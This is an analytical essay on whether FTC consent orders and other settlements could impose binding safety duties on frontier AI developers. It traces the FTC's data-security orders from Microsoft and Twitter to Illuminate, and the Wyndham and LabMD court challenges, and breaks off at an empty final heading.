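# Settlements and consent orders as a source of binding safety norms for AI developers

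## What a consent order is and whom it binds

A consent order is an order that a regulator issues against a company with the company's agreement, usually without any admission that the company broke the law. The company accepts a list of legally binding duties, and the regulator ends its case. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, has ended nearly all of its privacy cases with settlements, whose terms are public. Many of these settlements last twenty years and require much more than an end to the offending conduct. A company may also have to build a security program, pay an outside firm to check it, and tell the agency when something goes wrong.

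The FTC built much of American data security law by settling with one company after another, without a general statute on the subject. Regulators might use the same method to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test their models for specified risks, monitor them in operation and report harmful failures. But a consent order binds the company that agreed to it and imposes no obligations on its competitors.

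### Deception and unfairness

The FTC brings these cases under Section 5 of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Unfairness and deception have separate tests. The FTC (2025) defines deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decisions. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money.

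Unfairness is harder to prove. Under Section 5(n) of the Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh. The FTC may use established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision.

The FTC has little basis for a deception claim against a company that has promised nothing about security. It can still bring an unfairness claim, but it must then prove injury. Companies have also fought unfairness claims over weak data security by arguing that they lacked fair notice. The Constitution requires that a company be able to know what the law demands before the government punishes it.

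### Twitter, from the first inquiry to the penalty

Twitter, now called X, has been through every stage of the process, and through some stages twice. In 2009 hackers gained administrative control of the service, which let them see nonpublic user information and private tweets and send phony tweets from any account, according to the FTC's March 2011 notice of the settlement. The FTC charged Twitter with deception because its privacy policy had told users that the company was "very concerned about safeguarding" their personal information.

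These investigations are generally not public. The FTC's consumer protection staff gather evidence with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. A company that objects can petition the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

When FTC staff think they have a case, they draft a complaint and show it to the company. The company can either sign a settlement agreement or fight the case, first before an administrative law judge, then before the Commission, and then in a federal court of appeals. The FTC's rule on settlements, *Agreement*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), sets out what the company gives up by signing. The company waives further procedural steps and all right to challenge the order in court. It must admit the facts that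 give the FTC jurisdiction, but it may state that it does not admit breaking the law, and in that case it also waives any requirement that the Commission make findings of fact and conclusions of law. The order then has the same force against the company as one issued after a trial.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the Commission next puts the complaint, the agreement and the proposed order on the public record, normally for 30 days of comment. The Commission announced Twitter's proposed settlement in June 2010. The docket, *In the Matter of Twitter, Inc.*, lists letters to eight commenters, and the final order is dated March 2, 2011. Twitter paid no money. The order barred it for 20 years from misleading consumers about security and privacy and required a comprehensive security program, with an outside audit every other year for ten years, as the Associated Press (2011) reported.

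Compliance then became a matter of paperwork. The accounting firm PwC, as independent assessor for 2017 to 2019, produced an 85-page report, more than half of which listed Twitter's safeguards and PwC's tests of them. Twitter was breaking the order during those years. The FTC alleged in 2022 that from 2014 to 2019 more than 140 million users gave Twitter phone numbers or email addresses after it told them the details would help secure their accounts, and that Twitter also used the details to target advertising. Twitter says the misuse came to light through its own disclosure in October 2019. PwC was assigned to assess the security program, but Twitter broke a different term of the order, the ban on misrepresentation. An assessor who examines one part of an order offers little assurance about the rest.

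A federal court, not the FTC, imposes the penalty for breaking an FTC order. On May 25, 2022, the Department of Justice, in *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, announced a complaint and a settlement that needed a federal court's approval. The judge entered the settlement the next day. The $150 million penalty was a little over a dollar per affected user. A new FTC *Decision and Order* replaced the old one and started another twenty-year term. It added a privacy program to the security program, limited employees' access to personal data and required Twitter to notify the FTC of data breaches.

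It also let the agency question the company much faster. FTC staff can send written demands that the company must answer within fourteen days under penalty of perjury, a power X Corp. complains about in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). X counts more than two hundred such letters since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and puts the total cost of compliance at nearly $17 million.

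In that petition, filed on May 15, 2026, X asks the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it within the year. X argues that the people responsible have left, that other privacy laws already impose the same duties, that officials used the demand letters to press it over speech, and that the order draws engineers away from AI work at its sister company xAI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a libertarian group, supported the petition, while TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, used its comment to urge new procedural rules that would make consent decrees and investigations less open to abuse. Budington (2026) opposed the petition for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, arguing that a company should not escape its duties by changing its name. Three senators told the FTC in July that X had not come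 close to showing that the order was obsolete (MediaPost, *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026).

The Act requires the Commission to reopen an order when a company satisfactorily shows that changes in law or fact call for it. The Commission must decide on such a request within 120 days, a deadline that fell on September 12, 2026 in X's case. It may also reopen an order on its own initiative if it thinks the public interest requires it, so a twenty-year order can end early if the Commission no longer wants to keep it.

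### What a first violation costs

Twitter paid no civil penalty in 2011 because Section 5 of the FTC Act carries none for an ordinary first violation. The FTC can order a company to stop or ask a court for an injunction. It can also seek refunds for consumers under Section 19, but only after it has won an administrative order and all court review is over. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can seek penalties for a first violation when a company breaks a rule or statute that provides for them, such as the Telemarketing Sales Rule or the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, both cited in the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026).

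For years the agency got around this by using Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it seek injunctions directly in court. Courts had read that power to include repayment of money, and in one case a district court ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court reversed in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), holding that Section 13(b) authorizes neither restitution (paying victims back) nor disgorgement (giving up gains). According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the provision had been the FTC's primary means of getting money for first-time violations.

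Once an order is final, Section 5(l) makes each violation punishable by a civil penalty, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate offense. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum penalty from the Act's original $10,000 to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The amount stayed the same in 2026 because the government made no cost-of-living adjustment that year, as another agency explained in the Federal Register (2026). At that rate, a single failure that lasts a year exposes a company to about $19 million in penalties.

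In a second case, the government also needs to show only that the company broke a term of the order, which may be far easier than proving deception or unfairness. If an order requires quarterly tests, skipping one is a violation. The parties can also agree on duties that the FTC might never have won at trial. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a court may enter a consent decree that gives broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial.

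### Other kinds of settlement

Three other instruments resemble an FTC consent order but work differently. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. An assurance of voluntary compliance is a written promise that a state attorney general accepts instead of suing, or to end a suit, under a state consumer protection law. A private settlement is a contract between the parties to a dispute.

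| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts | Sanction for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consent order | The FTC, with the Justice Department suing for penalties | Commonly 20 years, unless the FTC ends it early | Up to $53,088 per violation, and court injunctions |
| Consent judgment | The parties, through the court that entered it | The term in the judgment, unless the court changes it | Contempt of court, including fines |
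| Assurance of voluntary compliance | The attorney general who accepted it | The term in the document | Varies by state |
| Private settlement | The parties | The term in the contract | Damages or an order to perform; contempt only if a court made the terms part of its own order |

State assurances vary the most. In Texas, the attorney general still has to sue over a breach, but the breach is prima facie evidence that the company violated the state's deceptive practices statute. Pennsylvania imposes a civil penalty for the breach itself, provided that the state filed the assurance in court.

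A settlement can also combine a court judgment with an FTC order. Twitter's 2022 settlement put the penalty in the judgment and most of the continuing duties in the order. A company may later dispute whether the court or the FTC is in charge. In November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

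### Companies that never signed

Congress did give the FTC one way to use an order against outsiders. Under Section 5(m)(1)(B), the agency can seek civil penalties from a company that was never party to a case if three conditions hold. First, in one of its own administrative cases, the Commission found a practice unfair or deceptive and prohibited it in a final cease-and-desist order. Second, the company engaged in the same practice after the order became final. Third, it had actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful. The maximum penalty is again $53,088 per violation.

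The provision covers any such order "other than a consent order," which excludes nearly everything the FTC has done on privacy and data security. The exclusion is easy to defend. A company that settles may admit nothing and waive findings, so no one has tested whether its conduct was illegal, and it would be odd to fine a competitor over a bargain it had no part in. Even when the order was litigated, Congress gave a company that was not a party to it considerable protection. The court tries the facts afresh and, if either side asks, reviews the Commission's view of the law.

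The FTC creates the necessary knowledge by mailing companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists practices condemned in its litigated orders. The agency returned to this long-neglected power as part of its effort to recover money after *AMG*, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *The FTC’s Newly Rediscovered Penalty Offense Authority* (2022). The notices cover subjects the FTC has litigated over the decades, such as furs, feather and down products, imitation coins, weight loss, and debt collection. None concerns data security. Two of the newer notices, on unsupported product claims and on misuse of information collected in confidence, could apply to an AI company that exaggerated its product's abilities or exploited what users confided to it, but neither would require the company to test a model before release.

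Litigation can produce a ruling that has force against a whole industry, but it is slow and the FTC may lose. Settlement is quicker and allows far more detailed duties, but they bind only one company.

### How a term spreads anyway

The text of a consent order determines which companies it legally binds. Whether its terms have become an industry norm depends on whether companies outside the order follow them, and whether anything happens to those that don't. On the first point, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 article by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that companies look to FTC settlements to guide their privacy practices, that the settlements work like a body of common law, and that their standards have grown specific enough to resemble rules.

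Terms spread most visibly when the FTC copies them from one consent order to another. Snapchat's 2014 order followed Twitter's 2011 order and required a privacy program monitored by an independent professional for 20 years, as the blogger Dissent (2014) noted in *The Anatomy of an FTC Privacy and Data Security Consent Order*. Two FTC commissioners wrote in 2022 that Twitter's order that year took its pairing of a privacy program with a security program from Facebook's 2019 settlement. Each order binds only the company that signs it, but other companies can infer from repeated terms what the FTC will probably ask of them. Repetition is weak evidence that a term changes anything. Dissent's post quotes the *New York Times* columnist Farhad Manjoo, who thought that such orders mostly lent legitimacy to "whatever moves the companies planned to make anyway."

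Lawyers' advice spreads an order's terms beyond the company it binds. Within three weeks of the 2022 Twitter order, the law firm ZwillGen published *FTC Strengthens Multi-Factor Authentication Standards in Twitter Order* (2022), about a clause that requires Twitter to offer users login protection that does not need a phone number. The title describes one company's obligation as a standard. The FTC encourages this reading and explained the same terms to other businesses on its blog. Insurers and large customers could go further by making a control from an FTC order a condition of coverage or of a supply contract. The duty would then be enforceable, but only under contract and only for companies that wanted the policy or the sale.

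Private lawsuits are less dependable. Twitter users brought a class action in California over the same use of phone numbers and email addresses that cost the company $150 million. The trial court dismissed it, and an appeal court affirmed in January 2026, finding that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the practice, according to X Corp. The FTC's settlement contained no ruling that either court had to follow. The California Supreme Court has since agreed to review the case to decide who may sue.

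The remaining route is for a legislature or an agency to write the term into a statute or a rule. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the FTC make rules that define unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which it can show partly by citing its past orders, and it must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. The procedure is laborious, but once a rule is in force, any company that knowingly breaks it owes penalties for a first violation, even if the company never signed a consent order.

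## The FTC's data security orders

The FTC has never completed a general data security rule under Section 18. Instead, it brought cases one at a time and settled nearly all of them, an approach the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, calls a "quasi–common law method." The earliest cases were against companies that had broken their promises about data security.

In June 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly emailed the 669 subscribers to a service that reminded people to take Prozac, an antidepressant. Lilly put all their addresses in the "To" line, where every subscriber could read them. The company had promised to keep such information confidential, so the FTC charged it with deception. The agency also faulted Lilly for not training or supervising the employee who wrote the software that sent the email. The May 2002 order required Lilly to put specific staff in charge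 of security, identify foreseeable risks, review its security program in writing every year and fix any problems found. The order did not require any particular technical measure.

Microsoft settled later that year over Passport, a service that let people log in to many websites with one account. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security and collected more information than its privacy policy disclosed, but did not allege a breach. The order became final in December 2002, and its language persisted for decades, according to DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), a study by Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Microsoft had to run a written security program with "administrative, technical and physical safeguards" suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. It had to put an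 employee in charge and look for risks in its training, its information systems and its defenses against attack. It then had to design safeguards of its own choosing, test them and keep the program up to date.

Companies that had made no promises about security could ignore these cases until 2005, when the FTC acted against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of membership warehouse stores. The FTC alleged that BJ's sent customers' card data unencrypted, did too little to limit wireless access to its store networks, and kept the data longer than it needed to. Thieves used counterfeit copies of the cards to make purchases. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* points out that BJ's had made no promise about security and that no statute required it to secure the data. The FTC called the weak security itself an unfair practice. BJ's settled, so no judge considered whether that was right, and the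 agency used the theory for a decade before an appeals court ruled on it.

In 2008 the FTC settled with TJX, the owner of T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, after an intruder stole tens of millions of card numbers. The agency alleged that TJX stored and sent card data in readable text, allowed weak administrator passwords, lacked firewalls and let its antivirus software go out of date. The order imposed a general duty to maintain a security program rather than specific fixes for these failures. The program was nearly the same as the one Microsoft had accepted six years earlier, and an independent assessor had to check it every two years.

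### A template written under a statute

The FTC created these duties without a general data security statute, but it took most of the wording from a rule that Congress had told it to write. The *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (1999) required the FTC and other agencies to set security standards for the financial firms they oversee. The FTC published its standards, the Safeguards Rule, in May 2002, three months before it announced the Microsoft settlement. The rule and the Microsoft order contain the same elements in much the same words: the written program, the employee in charge, the three areas of risk, the testing and the regular revision.

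The Safeguards Rule also required financial firms to choose service providers that could protect customer data, and to bind them by contract to do so. The Microsoft order left this requirement out, but the 2007 order against Guidance Software, a company that sold tools for investigating computer break-ins, included it. DFRLab finds the addition surprising at first glance, because Guidance was itself the service provider whose website let attackers in. A simple explanation is that the FTC had already written the clause for financial firms.

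Solove and Hartzog noticed the same borrowing in the FTC's complaints. They write that the agency's list of poor security practices mirrors the federal security rule for health data, and that many of the items go back to the Safeguards Rule. The FTC had therefore put its basic standard through public notice and comment once, for firms such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers, before it asked software companies and retailers to accept it in settlements. A regulator that tried the same method on AI developers would need a written standard to borrow, or it would have to negotiate one from scratch with a single company.

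### What the FTC has called unreasonable

The Atlantic Council study covers cases from 2002 to 2024. Wright and Hamin began with 306 privacy and security cases in the FTC's online library. They kept the 47 that involved a flaw in an information system or an outsider's break-in and that rested on Section 5 alone, which excluded cases under the Safeguards Rule. They then read the complaints, sorted the alleged failures into categories and checked their sorting with keyword searches. For this part they set aside three complaints about narrower false claims, such as one that a product used end-to-end encryption. These were the more common failures in the other 44, along with one recent addition:

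| Alleged failure | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Storing consumer data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known vulnerabilities open | 17 |
| Weak monitoring and control of network access | 14 |
| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| No proactive testing or auditing | 11 |
| Keeping data without a need for it | 10 |
| Weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 |
| No multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 3, all from 2022 or later |

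The counts are approximate. For commonly known vulnerabilities, for example, the study reports seventeen complaints but its note names fourteen.

To argue that a failure was unreasonable, the FTC usually pointed to expert warnings, cheap or free fixes, or earlier attacks of the same kind. In its 2003 complaint against the clothing company Guess, it said that experts had been warning about the flaw since at least 1997. Later it began to cite its own cases. In its complaint against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, it noted that its 2018 complaint against Uber had described the same careless handling of cloud credentials. Drizly had no part in the Uber case, so the FTC was using one company's settled case as evidence of what another company should have known. This gives a settlement some weight against outsiders, but because Drizly also settled, no court decided how much weight the Uber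 case should carry.

### General duties become specific

For most of this period the complaints grew more detailed while the required security program changed little. The FTC did add some terms for new kinds of product, such as requiring makers of phones and other devices, from 2013, to assess risks in product design and to handle outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had refused to settle, because the order was too vague to enforce. The FTC announced in January 2020 that it was writing more specific orders. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, took the ruling as notice that the agency had to reconsider how it develops and substantiates its claims.

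DFRLab counted the new terms in fourteen orders from 2019 to 2024. Twelve required routine penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Eight required controls on access to data, seven required the company to log and monitor access to sensitive information, and six required multifactor authentication. Nine set a deadline for the whole program, between 30 and 180 days after the order. The change is easiest to see with the allegations beside the terms:

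| Company and year of final order | What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| BJ's Wholesale Club (2005) | It sent card data unencrypted and kept it without a need | A written program with safeguards suited to the company; no specific duty to encrypt or delete |
| Chegg, an education technology company (2023) | It lacked multifactor authentication and had no process for deleting old data | Multifactor authentication; a public schedule for deleting data |
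| Illuminate Education (2026) | It stored student data in plain text, had no full incident response plan until November 2022, and had no process for deleting old data until March 2022 | Encryption of all covered data; an incident response plan; deletion of unneeded data within 90 days; a public deletion schedule |

Illuminate sells software that schools use to manage student records. According to the FTC, a hacker reached the personal data of 10.1 million students, and a vendor had warned Illuminate about its weaknesses almost two years earlier. The complaint, as summarized in the Federal Register (2025), alleged that the intruder had unrestricted access for 13 days and that Illuminate failed to tell school districts as promptly as it had promised. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how fast it will report a breach. It also requires Illuminate to notify the FTC whenever it notifies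 another federal, state or local government body that someone may have obtained consumers' information without authorization. If no other law requires Illuminate to report a breach to a government body, and it doesn't choose to, the order doesn't require it to tell the FTC.

The orders still include general terms alongside the specific ones, requiring companies to assess foreseeable risks and design safeguards against them. Keeping this general duty makes sense in an order that may last twenty years, because specific rules can become outdated. Between 2008 and 2011 the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 the agency's own technology blog advised companies to rethink the practice, because research had found that it did little for security. A 2010 order with a fixed rule on password changes would have required the practice until 2030. However,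 an agency can check far more easily whether a company has encrypted its data than whether its safeguards are "appropriate."

In a few cases the FTC also gave individuals duties that continue after they leave the company. For ten years, Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, must set up a security program at any future company that he runs or controls, or where he is a senior officer, if it collects data on more than 25,000 people.

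### Shorter terms

The Illuminate order lasts ten years instead of the usual twenty. The FTC's order with the cryptocurrency company Illusory Systems also lasts ten years, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders* notes. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff to examine whether the twenty-year default still makes sense, according to Swift and Vasant's *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders* (2026).

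Lawyers for regulated companies had been pressing for shorter orders. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, used the dispute over X's petition to argue that the FTC had not seriously revisited the 20-year default in decades. A Bloomberg Law opinion piece, *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair*, reports that from January 2018 to May 2025 the FTC brought at least 21 actions against parties already under one of its consumer protection orders, 17 of them within the order's first ten years. These figures support a shorter term only if the other four cases did not matter much. The government's second case against Twitter came in the twelfth year of Twitter's order, although the violations dated from the first ten years.

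The FTC has not granted every request for relief from an order. Scott Zuckerman, whose company sold the phone-monitoring app SpyFone, asked in June 2025 to have his order lifted or changed, and the agency refused.

### Order terms in rules and state laws

In 2021 the FTC rewrote the Safeguards Rule, and the new text resembles its recent orders. Financial firms under its jurisdiction must encrypt customer data in storage and in transit, use multifactor authentication, limit and log access, and keep a written incident response plan. They must generally dispose of a customer's information within two years of last using it to provide a product or service. They must also run a penetration test every year unless they monitor their systems continuously. Most of these duties took effect in June 2023, and smaller firms are exempt from some of them.

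Since May 2024, an amendment adopted in October 2023 has required firms to report a breach of unencrypted data about 500 or more consumers to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Uber's 2018 order and Twitter's 2022 order had already required those companies to report breaches to the agency. The rule covers every firm of the relevant kind, but Congress gave the FTC no power to seek civil penalties for a first violation.

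When the FTC proposed the changes to the rule in 2019, it said that it had drawn mainly on New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies and on a model law for insurers. This suggests that the orders were not a trial run for the rule, although they came first. By then regulators broadly agreed on what good security involved, and the orders were one of several places where they wrote it down.

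Some states have gone further and applied the standard to businesses in general. New York's *SHIELD Act* (2019) covers any business that holds private information about New York residents on its computers. The reasonable safeguards it lists are similar to those in Microsoft's 2002 consent order with the FTC, and include an employee in charge, a search for foreseeable risks, staff training, regular testing, and contracts that bind service providers. Massachusetts regulations in force since 2010 require a written security program and encryption of personal information on laptops. Businesses covered by these rules must follow them whether or not the FTC has investigated them.

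### Do settlements make common law?

Solove and Hartzog accept that a consent order is legally more like a contract than a precedent, and that the FTC is free to depart from its earlier orders. But they argue that it rarely does, and that lawyers rely on the orders as they would on court decisions. Lawyers had little else to rely on. Of the 154 privacy complaints Solove and Hartzog reviewed, only six came without a settlement, and only one had led to a judicial opinion. They argue that the FTC's standard grew the way negligence law did. In negligence cases, courts began with a duty of reasonable care and applied it to one set of facts after another until they arrived at something close to rules.

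Much of their evidence comes from people who worked on these cases. Toby Levin, an FTC attorney until 2005, told them that internal memos proposing a new case typically cited earlier complaints and consent orders as precedent. David Vladeck, who had run the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that lawyers defending companies cited them too. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer in private practice, read each order as soon as it appeared. After leaving the FTC at the end of a long career, Joel Winston was surprised by how closely businesses and their lawyers studied every word. All four knew the work well, but three had been FTC officials, and they mostly described the habits of lawyers.

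Critics reply that a common law needs courts. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that some fifty complaints and settlements do not amount to common law in the traditional legal sense. It adds that the FTC's process differs so much from civil litigation that it probably produces different rules. A judge hears both sides argue over the facts and explains which is right, whereas in a settlement the agency writes the complaint and the company stops contesting it. The complaint may list seven failures and allege that they were unreasonable "taken together," so other companies cannot tell whether any one of them would have been illegal alone.

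The critics are also right that a settlement is weak evidence that the FTC had a strong case. Solove and Hartzog themselves list reasons to settle that have nothing to do with guilt. A company usually faces no fine for a first violation, so it saves little by winning. Litigation is expensive, courts have tended to defer to the agency, and a company can settle without admitting guilt. Wolf acknowledged that companies often sign to avoid publicity, even when they might have won.

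Vladeck answered that FTC staff "wouldn't bring a close case" and that many of the security lapses were egregious by any measure. This is plausible, since many of the complaints concern unencrypted data and well-known flaws. But the claim comes from an official who oversaw such cases, and only a few companies tested it in court. The hotel company Wyndham and LabMD both refused to settle, and the appeals courts reached opposite results.

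Solove and Hartzog also point out that outsiders can comment on a proposed order. These comments can improve its terms. In the Illuminate case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the draft let the company keep any data it held "in connection with" its services, a phrase that could cover almost anything. In response, the FTC limited this to data "reasonably necessary" to provide the services and required Illuminate to publish its deletion schedule. Comments are still a poor substitute for a trial, because nobody cross-examines witnesses or makes the agency prove its allegations.

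Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, proposed a narrower approach: the FTC could treat a company's lack of an affirmative data security policy as the unfair practice. Companies would then know in advance what the law required. But a company could write a policy and remain insecure, which is why the FTC's orders also require testing and outside assessment. Solove and Hartzog accurately describe how lawyers use the orders, but the critics better explain how the FTC makes them.

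### Companies that were not parties

There is little good evidence that these orders made other companies more secure. Levin told Solove and Hartzog that "the more responsible companies" would act on the practices described in a settlement. She said the FTC might wait to see whether an order got the attention it wanted, and bring more cases or send warning letters if it did not. Solove and Hartzog also cite a 2011 study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, which drew on interviews with corporate privacy officers and found that the FTC had been important in shaping how companies understood privacy. DFRLab states that other companies have used the orders as a guide but gives no figures. *FTC's UnCommon Law* (2015), a set of slides critical of the agency, asserts that FTC guidance does not "broadly inform industry or change datasec norms."

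Some companies had security weaknesses that the FTC had already faulted at others. The agency announced its settlement with BJ's in June 2005. The next month, intruders began taking card data from TJX, helped by some of the same weaknesses as at BJ's, and they continued on and off until December 2006. In 2003, the FTC first faulted a company for leaving its website open to SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a web form. DFRLab found nine such complaints, the latest about two decades after the first.

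The orders may have had an effect despite these repeat failures. A retailer that read the BJ's order and fixed its networks would not appear in an FTC complaint, so the complaints cannot be used to count the companies that improved. Any improvement could also have had other causes. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and in 2004 the card networks introduced a common security standard that merchants had to meet by contract. A convincing study would have to measure companies' defenses before and after an order and separate its influence from these other pressures. Neither Solove and Hartzog nor DFRLab tried to do that.

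The FTC treats this kind of deterrence as part of an order's purpose. In June 2026, it replied to a member of the public who had complained that Illuminate faced no monetary consequence. The FTC said that its orders must deter violations "by Illuminate and others in the marketplace" and that it was confident this one would, but it offered no evidence from earlier orders.

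## Wyndham and LabMD, the companies that refused to settle

Wyndham, a hotel company, and LabMD, a medical laboratory, each fought the FTC's data security charges as far as a federal appeals court. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over weak security and had never told businesses what security the law required, but it lost in 2015. LabMD won in 2018 because the judges found the FTC's order too vague to enforce.

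### Three intrusions at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details in a computer system that Wyndham managed and that connected to its network in Phoenix, Arizona. Judge Ambro (2015), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, recounted the FTC's version of what followed.

In April 2008 hackers broke into the local network of a Phoenix hotel. They guessed user names and passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's own network, then took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. Hackers got in again in March 2009 and took card details for about 50,000 people. Wyndham noticed two months later, after guests complained of fraudulent charges, and then found malware from the first attack on the systems of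 more than thirty hotels. Late in 2009 hackers broke in a third time and took card details for about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of that intrusion in January 2010, when a credit card company passed on its cardholders' complaints.

The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012 and put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more. It alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card data in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros," after the system's developer. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices," so the FTC alleged deception as well as unfairness.

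Wyndham asked the trial court to dismiss the case, lost, and appealed on the unfairness claim before any trial. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that hears cases from New Jersey, therefore had to take the FTC's allegations as true. It decided only whether weak security could be unfair and whether Wyndham had fair notice that it could be. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security was unfair.

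### The FTC's authority

Wyndham argued that a company acts unfairly only when it behaves unscrupulously, and that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. Ambro rejected both points. The Supreme Court had long since refused to require unscrupulous conduct, and a company can be liable for someone else's crime if it made the crime easier and could have foreseen it. Wyndham did not argue that the intrusions were unforeseeable. It warned that the FTC might next sue supermarkets that were "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels." Ambro replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

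Wyndham also pointed to later statutes on financial data, children's privacy and the disposal of consumer records. It argued that Congress would not have needed to give the FTC these specific powers if Section 5 already covered data security. But all three statutes went beyond Section 5 by requiring the agency to write rules, which had otherwise been optional, and the children's privacy law also let it use a quicker procedure than the one in Section 18.

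The FTC had argued that Wyndham's guests could not reasonably avoid their injury, partly because the company's privacy policy misled them. Ambro found this plausible, and his ruling left open whether the claim would have survived without the policy. The FTC had no such policy to rely on in its 2005 case against BJ's Wholesale Club.

A year before the ruling, Hartzog and Solove (2014) defended the FTC's authority on broader grounds in *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*. They argued that Congress made Section 5 broad on purpose, because legislators thought that defining every unfair practice would be an endless task. They considered it normal for the FTC to share a subject with other agencies, and thought that without the FTC, large industries would have no data security regulator. They also thought the FTC had been too cautious, since it mostly pursued egregious offenders and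 enforced norms that industry already accepted. That caution made the agency's cases easier to defend. Wyndham, which had suffered three intrusions and had allegedly left some files unencrypted, was a favorable defendant for a first test.

### What Wyndham could have known

Wyndham's other main argument was that fair notice entitled it to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. Courts apply that demanding standard when they defer to an agency's reading of a statute or regulation, because outsiders find it hard to predict what an agency will decide. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by Ambro's count, that the FTC had issued no rule or decision on data security that deserved deference. If so, the judges had to interpret Section 5 for themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant.

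That is a much lower standard. A civil statute that regulates business fails it only if it is so vague that it amounts to "no rule or standard at all." Ambro explained that, for data security, the unfairness test in Section 5(n) compares the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of stronger protection. He admitted there would be borderline cases, but a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. After the second intrusion, Wyndham could certainly have foreseen that.

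Ambro treated the FTC's complaints differently from its consent orders. He reasoned that complaints could help a company see that it was at risk, because the commissioners vote on each one and so reveal which practices they think fail the cost-benefit test. He compared the case against Wyndham with the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions and found that every allegation in the older complaint closely matched one against Wyndham, including weak passwords, poor barriers between computers and a failure to detect intruders. A 2007 FTC guidebook for businesses had also advised against many of the same practices.

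In a footnote, however, he agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders "were of little use to it" in working out what Section 5 specifically required. The companies that signed them had admitted no liability, and the orders mostly set out what those companies had to do in future. This is a reason not to read an order's terms as a statement of the law. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, a company learns more from the FTC's allegations against other companies than from the terms those companies later accepted.

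Even the complaints had limits as guidance. Ambro acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read them. When the judges asked how a company would have known to look, the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency does, but could give no example of the FTC telling the public to consult its complaints and orders. This did not help Wyndham, which never claimed to have been unaware of the complaints and orders. In its reply brief, Wyndham (2014) argued that "Unlitigated Consent Decrees Do Not Provide Fair Notice," whether or not anyone had read them.

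Ambro left open how much notice a company would deserve if a court deferred to the FTC's reading of Section 5. That situation is now less likely to arise, because the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the general rule that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Companies that challenge an FTC complaint will probably face the lower standard that Wyndham faced.

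### Settlements or industry practice

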